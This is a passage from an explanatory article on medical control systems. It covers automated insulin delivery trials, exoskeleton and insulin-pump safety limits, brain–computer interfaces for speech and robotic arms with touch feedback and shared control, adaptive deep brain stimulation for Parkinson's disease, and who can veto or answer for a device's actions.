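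Some trials have omitted meal announcements for whole days. The review *Fully closed-loop systems* describes Pancreas4ALL, in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp used an open-source controller for three periods of three days. In one period they entered their carbohydrates, in another they announced meals without a carbohydrate count, and in the third they announced nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three, but the trial was too small to detect modest differences between the methods. These figures are much higher than those for the missed meal, partly because they include nights, when the participants weren't eating.

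Automated insulin delivery has been tested over longer periods in people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin and may also make too little. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 26 adults who also needed dialysis. Each spent 20 days using CamAPS HX, which doesn't require users to announce meals, and 20 days on their conventional treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% without it, a difference of about 3.6 hours a day. They also spent slightly less time with glucose that was too low. The automated system used an especially fast insulin, which may have contributed to the improvement.

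### Which controllers use machine learning

The three exoskeletons, by Luo, Yuan, and Song and Kang, are research devices that use neural networks. The main commercial insulin systems use classical control instead. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G uses proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which bases the dose on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. CamAPS FX uses model predictive control, which calculates how glucose would respond to different dosing plans over the next few hours, delivers only the first part of the best plan and recalculates after the next reading. Tandem's Control-IQ also uses a model to predict glucose. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), a trial of adolescents' unannounced breakfasts, lists both PID and model predictive control among its keywords.

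Small trials have tested neural networks as controllers for insulin pumps. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports the university's trial with 15 adults. The network kept glucose in range for almost as long as the university's existing algorithm and needed far less computing. According to the trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the network was an implementation of the existing predictive controller, which explains why the results were so close. Its advantage is that it could run on the small processor in a pump. The trial doesn't show that a learned controller can treat diabetes better. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a later pilot in which six adults used a miniature network for a week in ordinary life, with flexible options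 for announcing meals.

Insulin controllers can also adapt to their users, but developers do this cautiously. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested a system that adjusted itself once a week and concluded that the adjustment method needed more work. Song and Kang's exoskeleton, by contrast, adapts every few seconds. Slower adaptation makes sense for insulin because meals, exercise and illness affect each day's glucose, so a controller that learned from one unusual day could give the wrong doses the next.

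### Torque limits and dose limits

Nobody can approve 50 or 100 torque commands a second, so exoskeleton researchers limit what any command can do. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, software limited the torque to 12 N m, an operator watched throughout and there was an emergency stop. If the device pushes on the thigh 40 cm from the hip, 12 N m produces a force of 30 N, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. A healthy adult's hip muscles can easily overcome that. However, the motors could produce 25 N m, so the protection depended on the software limit working. Pruyn and colleagues found that peaks of 5 to 12 N m were enough for their patients, although their device could deliver 45 N m. They suggest designing future devices for a lower peak, mainly to save weight. Weaker motors would also limit the torque if the software failed.

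Patients can rely less on their own strength for protection, because a weak leg may not be able to resist a push that would barely affect a healthy one. Even a gentle push at the wrong moment could make someone stumble.

Turning off an exoskeleton's motors is usually a safe response to a fault, because the wearer, unlike a humanoid robot, can stand without them. Luo and colleagues' controller sets its assistance to zero if the hip's range of movement differs by more than 50% from that in the walking, running or climbing it learned from. The wearer then has to carry the device unassisted, which may be hard halfway up a flight of stairs.

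Stopping an insulin pump is much less effective, because nobody can remove insulin already under the skin. The remedy is to eat sugar or, in an emergency, get an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Both take time, and the injection usually requires another person.

| | Hip exoskeleton | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on output | Maximum torque | Maximum dose, and a pause when glucose is low or falling |
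| How a mistake first appears | A push at the wrong moment | A change in glucose, often much later |
| What counteracts it | The wearer's muscles | Sugar or glucagon |
| Fallback | No torque | A preset rate of insulin |
| Who can interrupt | The wearer or an operator | The wearer, if awake, or someone nearby |

The controller has to limit the total amount of active insulin as well as each dose, because a pump limited to 0.5 units every five minutes could still deliver 6 units in an hour. These limits matter most when the sensor is wrong. If it reads 13 mmol/L when the true level is 7, the earlier rule calls for 2 units, which would lower the person's glucose to a dangerous 1 mmol/L. Further readings from the same faulty sensor would not reveal the mistake.

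If the sensor signal disappears, pumps commonly return to open-loop delivery at a preset rate. That is safer than stopping insulin, because people with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. But small errors in the preset rate add up. If it is 0.2 units an hour too high, the user receives 1.6 extra units during eight hours of sleep, enough to lower their glucose by 4.8 mmol/L once all the extra insulin has acted.

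The dialysis trial recorded one case of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that the person needs help from someone else, during the period of automated treatment. The trial's average for low glucose was good, but the algorithm was not operating when this case occurred, so it could not reduce the insulin. An alarm can warn the user when automation stops, but a sleeping user has to wake up and respond. They may be unable to, because very low glucose causes confusion and can cause unconsciousness.

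## Brain–computer interfaces: decoding, touch and shared control

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. It can help people whose muscles are no longer active enough to control a joystick or a wristband. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain so a person can feel what a robotic hand is touching.

### From electrode to word

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who used a BCI at home for nearly two years. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had left him paralysed, with speech that only expert interpreters could follow. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles.

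When he tries to speak, nerve cells near the electrodes produce brief voltage spikes. Software counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the signal's power, which gives 512 numbers every 20 ms. The decoder's neural network uses these numbers to estimate every 80 ms which of 39 speech sounds he is attempting. Its language models then choose the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

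The second stage, a language model, can change the word favored by the first. Suppose the network gives the sound "p" a probability of 0.6 and "b" a probability of 0.4, so "pat" is more likely than "bat" based on sound alone. If the preceding words were "he swung the", the language model might rate "bat" a hundred times as likely as "pat". Multiplying each sound's probability by the word's relative likelihood gives "bat" a score of 0.4 × 100 = 40, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "pat". This usually corrects a mistake, but it creates one if the speaker meant "pat".

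The man gets visual feedback because the words appear on a screen as he speaks. He can correct each sentence and rate its accuracy, and the software keeps retraining the decoder in the background. He also adapted, switching from voicing the words as well as he could to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. Unless he turns on a privacy mode, the system saves his data for training later decoders.

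He used the BCI for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. With a head-operated mouse or an interpreter, he had managed six to seven words a minute. The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right when he repeated sentences from a screen. Everyday use was harder, and the decoder got 53% of his sentences completely right. He corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct and the remaining 8% as incorrect.

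Sentence length explains some of the gap. If errors were independent, a 20-word sentence would be decoded perfectly 85% of the time at 99.2% word accuracy, but only 49% of the time at 96.5%, the figure from tests of his silent speech.

The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of 196 small squares, his bit rate was equivalent to roughly one correct selection every 2.6 s, compared with 9.5 s with an eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at about 2 s against 3 s with the implant. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, is therefore good enough for large buttons. He generally used his gaze for the BCI's own menus and the implant for his personal computer.

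### Implants and scalp electrodes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes in a cap. The skull and scalp weaken and blur the signals, so neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity, and each added electrode provides less new information. People have still used these signals to control cursors, wheelchairs, drones and robotic arms, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

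| | Electrodes in the brain's cortex | Electrodes on the scalp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Spikes from nerve cells near each electrode | Blurred activity from a wide area |
| Channels | 256 in Card and colleagues' system | Usually a few dozen |
| Main risks | Surgery, infection and a device that may move or fail | Very few |
| Finest control shown | Open-ended speech, or a robotic arm that moves in ten independent ways | Usually a few commands, or movement in two or three dimensions |

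*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release from the UCLA Samueli engineering school promoting a scalp-based system, claims that the risks and costs of surgery outweigh the benefits implants currently offer. That claim is hard to apply to the man with ALS, whose implant lets him communicate about eight times as fast as before. But he is one person, and his implant has drawbacks that a healthier user might not accept. Its wires pass through his skin, his carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and he can't take the equipment out of the house.

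Companies are trying to remove these drawbacks with wireless implants that sit entirely under the skin. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a digest of the company's announcements, reports that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and trials in four countries, but no approval from any health authority. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse effects from the device. Some of the implant's threads pulled back in the first participant, and the company then changed its methods. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial of device control and another of speech, with a trial of artificial vision to follow.

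A competitor, Paradromics, started human trials of its speech implant in 2026. In October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it drop the requirement that participants live within four hours' drive of one of its trial centres. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced companies are moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials, which regulators rely on when they consider approval.

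### Touch from a robotic hand

A person who guides a robotic hand by sight alone has trouble telling when its fingers have a firm grip. In an experiment published in 2021, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh added a sense of touch. Their participant was a man with tetraplegia, or paralysis affecting all four limbs, from a spinal injury ten years before he joined the study.

Electrodes in the man's motor cortex, the area that commands movement, recorded his attempts to move. A decoder turned this activity into five speeds, three for moving the hand, one for turning the wrist and one for closing the fingers. When the robotic fingers met an object, sensors measured the force on them. A second set of electrodes then stimulated the brain area that normally receives touch signals, with more current for greater force. The man felt the contact in his own palm and fingers. Both the decoder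 and the rule for setting the current were simple linear formulas, so this experiment needed no large neural network.

He picked up eight kinds of object and put each on a platform, and he poured water from one cup into another. He tried each of these nine tasks three times per session, and completed four sessions with touch and four without. He could score up to three points on each task.

| | With touch | Without touch |
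|---|---|---|
| Median score out of 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Median time for a successful attempt | 10.2 s | 20.9 s |
| Median time between touching and lifting the object | 4.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Attempts completed in under 5 s | 15 of 108 | 1 of 108 |
| Successful attempts | 81 of 108 | 78 of 108 |

Touch feedback made the man much faster but hardly changed how often he succeeded. He saved time mainly while grasping, because he didn't need to spend as long positioning the fingers by eye. He seldom dropped anything with or without the feedback, but most of the objects were rigid, so he lost nothing by squeezing too hard. Fragile objects, such as an egg or a paper cup, would have been a harder test of the feedback.

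Neither practice nor better decoding easily explains the result. He had trained for about two years with steady scores, improved as soon as the touch became reliable and fell back when it stopped. In separate tests, the decoder worked slightly worse on the days with touch. But he knew when he had touch feedback, and he also reached for objects about a quarter faster with it, before any contact could have produced a sensation. The researchers attribute the faster reaching to confidence. In a second test, he carried an object across a table as many times as he could in two minutes. He averaged 17.8 transfers with touch and 15.8 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

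Later work has tried to make artificial touch more specific. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with tetraplegia adjusted their own stimulation until it suited each of several virtual objects. Without visual cues, they could later match the sensations to the objects better than chance, although they confused objects that would feel alike.

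### Why a voice has to be fast

Text on a screen is a poor substitute for a voice in a lively conversation. After the man with ALS finishes a sentence, Card and colleagues' newest decoder typically takes 1.8 s to produce the final text, and more than 5 s for sentences of 20 words or more. A friend talking at 150 words a minute says four or five words in 1.8 s, so the man may miss his chance to object.

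*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes an alternative from the University of California, Davis, that produces sound directly instead of text. It also uses 256 electrodes in the speech area of a man with ALS. NR Times' *Tech enables man with ALS to ‘speak’ in real time* gives the delay as 25 ms, similar to the delay in hearing one's own voice. The review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* gives less than 10 ms, perhaps because that figure excludes part of the path from electrode to loudspeaker.

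The delay is short enough that the man can interrupt people. He can also hear the voice as he produces it and adjust it, which allowed him to change his intonation and sing short melodies. With a one-second delay, a speaker would hear each syllable too late to correct its pitch.

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes current speech implants as one-directional because they don't stimulate the brain. Users still get feedback by hearing the decoded speech, and an early experiment suggests that this is useful. In *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis*, a volunteer with near-total paralysis heard each decoded vowel within 50 ms. With practice, his rate of hitting the intended vowel rose from 45% to 70%.

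Training a voice decoder is difficult when the user can't speak clearly. The participant in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* could talk, so researchers recorded her voice and brain activity together while she read 100 words aloud. This let them train a decoder to reproduce the sound from the brain activity. The Davis team had no clear recordings of their participant's attempted speech to train on, so they needed a workaround.

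Faster decoding also seems to be less accurate. According to Particle.news' *Brain Implant Enables Real-Time Speech for Man With ALS*, listeners understood nearly 60% of the synthesised speech. The text decoder's 99.2% came from a different test, so the two figures can't be compared directly. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because a text decoder can use the end of a sentence to revise the beginning, while a voice system can't change a sound that people have already heard. A user might want both, with the fast voice for chatting and the text for a doctor's appointment.

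### An assistant that guesses the goal

A second source of information can compensate for poor brain signals. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined an EEG cap with an AI assistant that uses a camera to view the scene. The assistant infers, without eye tracking, what the person is probably trying to reach and helps move a cursor or robotic arm there.

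Four people took part, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. The first task was to move a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. The second was to use the arm to move four blocks to designated positions on a table. UCLA Samueli reports that everyone completed both tasks significantly faster with the assistant.

The assistant improved the paralysed participant's cursor control almost fourfold, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. He moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not complete the task without it. Eduardo Fernández, an outside expert commenting for the centre, points out that this result comes from a single patient and that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The participant could also presumably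 use his hands, so he does not represent the people who would need such an arm most.

It is also hard to tell from the completion time how much of the work the person did. On a table with four blocks and a few marked positions, an assistant that can see the scene already has most of the information it needs. A good check is to feed the assistant meaningless brain signals and see how often it still completes the task. The difference between that rate and the rate with real signals would indicate how much the user contributed.

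### Two commands, one movement

*A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* defines shared control as merging the decoder's output with information from sensors in the surroundings. Designers have mainly used it for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. One simple way to merge two commands is a weighted sum:

combined command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

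The weight α runs from 0 (full user control) to 1 (full machine control). The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe the Los Angeles system.

In a simple example, a robotic arm sits between two cups. A positive command sends it to the right-hand cup and a negative one to the left. The user wants the right-hand cup, so the decoded command averages +1, with bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of 2. The machine has inferred the goal correctly and sends exactly +1. If the user then decides on the left-hand cup, their decoded command averages −1, but the machine still sends +1.

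| Machine's weight α | Arm goes to the chosen cup | Arm obeys a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 16% |

Giving the machine's steady command more weight reduces the effect of the noise and raises the success rate, but it also reduces the effect of the user's attempts to change course. At a machine weight of 0.75, the combined command after a change of mind averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, which is still toward the unwanted cup however long the user resists.

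Most tests would miss this problem. In both Los Angeles tasks, the researchers told participants what to do, so nobody had a reason to change their mind. A high weight can also raise the success rate even if the machine sometimes guesses wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten and the weight is 0.75, the arm reaches the chosen cup in about 90% of attempts, compared with 69% without help. An engineer who set the weight using only the success rate would give the machine nearly all the control. In a fairer test, researchers would tell participants to switch targets partway through some attempts and report those attempts separately.

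The machine could also give way when the user keeps resisting. A single noisy command is weak evidence that the user has changed their mind. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 commands has a quarter as much noise and would point in the right direction 98% of the time. At 20 commands a second, collecting 16 takes 0.8 s, during which an arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 16 cm towards the wrong cup. Errors in real brain signals often persist from one moment to the next, so the machine would probably need longer.

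*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes designs in which a particular brain signal triggers a movement that the machine then carries out alone. These can outperform direct control, but the paper cites evidence that users preferred to keep more control themselves. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* highlights a system in which more autonomy greatly reduced users' workload without making them less accurate. These findings are compatible, since people may accept help with an exhausting task and still resent losing the ability to redirect it. An adjustable weight would let users choose how much control to keep.

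### Deep brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Electrodes far below the brain's surface deliver electrical pulses that ease problems with movement. Conventional stimulation is continuous and open-loop. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* explains that it doesn't respond to changes in the patient's condition, although symptoms can vary a good deal during the day.

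Adaptive stimulation adjusts its current in response to brain activity, without any deliberate act by the patient. The implant measures beta power, the strength of a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. A simple version has one threshold, while in the dual-threshold version a clinician sets an upper and a lower limit. With limits of 10 and 20 in arbitrary units and a permitted current of 2 to 3 milliamps, a reading of 25 would make the current rise towards 3 milliamps, a reading of 6 would make it fall towards 2, and a reading between the limits would leave it unchanged.

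These rules don't use a learned model. A clinician can read and change every setting, which is an advantage in a device that alters someone's brain activity all day. But the rules can still respond to bad readings. If electrical interference raises the measured beta power, the device will increase the current when the patient doesn't need it.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, concludes that adaptive stimulation is feasible and safe for long-term use but raises several doubts about the trial's results. The analysis left out 34% of the participants because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals weren't good enough. Only 30 people tolerated both versions of adaptive stimulation. It beat continuous stimulation in about 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the version. If the two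 treatments were equally good and there were no ties, adaptive stimulation would do better in about half of patients by chance. However, 43 people chose to stay on it for the extended follow-up.

*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons between kinds of stimulation were also unblinded, so patients' expectations may have influenced the results. It describes a related approach for people whose feet seem to stick to the floor as they walk. This approach adjusts the current according to how long each burst of beta activity lasts. The patients' walking improved, but no more than with continuous stimulation.

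A smaller study of ordinary treatment, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, had similarly mixed results. Eight patients, who knew which treatment they were receiving, rated their symptoms at home during two weeks of each. Well-being improved significantly across the group, but only three patients showed a clear individual improvement. Six stayed on adaptive stimulation.

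Adaptive stimulation is nevertheless further along in development than the speech and arm implants. European regulators and the FDA approved Medtronic's system in early 2025. The evidence doesn't yet show who will benefit, but it supports offering adaptive stimulation to patients who still have troublesome symptoms on continuous stimulation and checking whether it helps each one.

### Who can veto

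The man with ALS can check a decoded sentence on the screen and reject it before a synthetic voice reads it aloud, but this slows the conversation. When the voice follows his brain activity within 25 ms, he has no time to check and can only correct a wrong word after it is spoken, as other speakers do.

A robotic arm needs a way to stop it mid-movement that, as with a walking robot, doesn't depend on the part that may be at fault. In the cup example, the decoder gets the direction wrong 31% of the time without help, and a "stop" command decoded from the same signals could be just as unreliable.

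The man with ALS can switch his cursor control on and off by looking at a button for 0.5 to 1 s. This would still work if the decoder failed, because it uses a separate channel. If he were controlling an arm moving at 20 cm/s, it would travel another 10 to 20 cm while he looked at the button, so the arm would also need limits on its speed and force. Someone who can't move their eyes reliably would depend on a carer to press the button.

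A patient with adaptive brain stimulation can't feel the beta rhythm or approve each change in current. They can only refuse the treatment as a whole, which in practice means noticing side effects and asking to go back to continuous stimulation. Until then, the clinician's limits on the current have to protect them. Artificial touch raises a similar problem, because a faulty sensor in a robotic hand could make its user feel a firm grip on a cup that is slipping.

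### Whose movement was it?

People judge whether they caused a movement partly by comparing it with what they expected to happen. When an assistant moves an arm exactly where the user wanted, the movement can therefore feel like the user's own skill. This is pleasant and may even be the aim, but it makes it hard for users to know how much they depend on the machine. They could find out by turning the assistance off for a few practice movements. A display could also show the user's command and the assistant's as separate arrows while the arm moves.

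Suppose an arm knocks hot coffee over a carer and investigators check the log. If it records a user command of −1, a machine command of +1 and a weight of 0.75, the machine moved the arm against the user's command. A recorded user command of +1 is harder to interpret, because the user may have wanted to go right, or may have wanted to go left and been misread by the decoder. The log contains only the decoder's output, so it isn't independent evidence of what the user intended.

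One could still hold the user responsible because they knew that the arm made mistakes and used it near hot coffee, much as a driver might set off with weak brakes. The opposing argument is that responsibility requires control. On this view, whoever chose the machine's weight should take the blame if it is above 0.5, because the machine then overrides the user's objection on average. This argument is more convincing if the manufacturer set the weight and the user could neither see nor change it. The comparison with the driver is fairer if the user understood the risk and turned up the assistance to save effort.

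Speech raises the same question, because the language model contributes to the sentence much as the assistant contributes to the movement. The model's contribution is harder to notice, since its errors can be fluent. One sentence that the man with ALS rated as only "mostly correct" was about someone creating "a video game for killer whales", and a listener could not have told which words were wrong. It seems fair to treat a sentence as his if he has read and approved it, but less fair if a loudspeaker played it before he approved it. For a will or consent to an operation, it would be worth asking him to confirm his answer with the eye tracker, which doesn't depend on the decoder.
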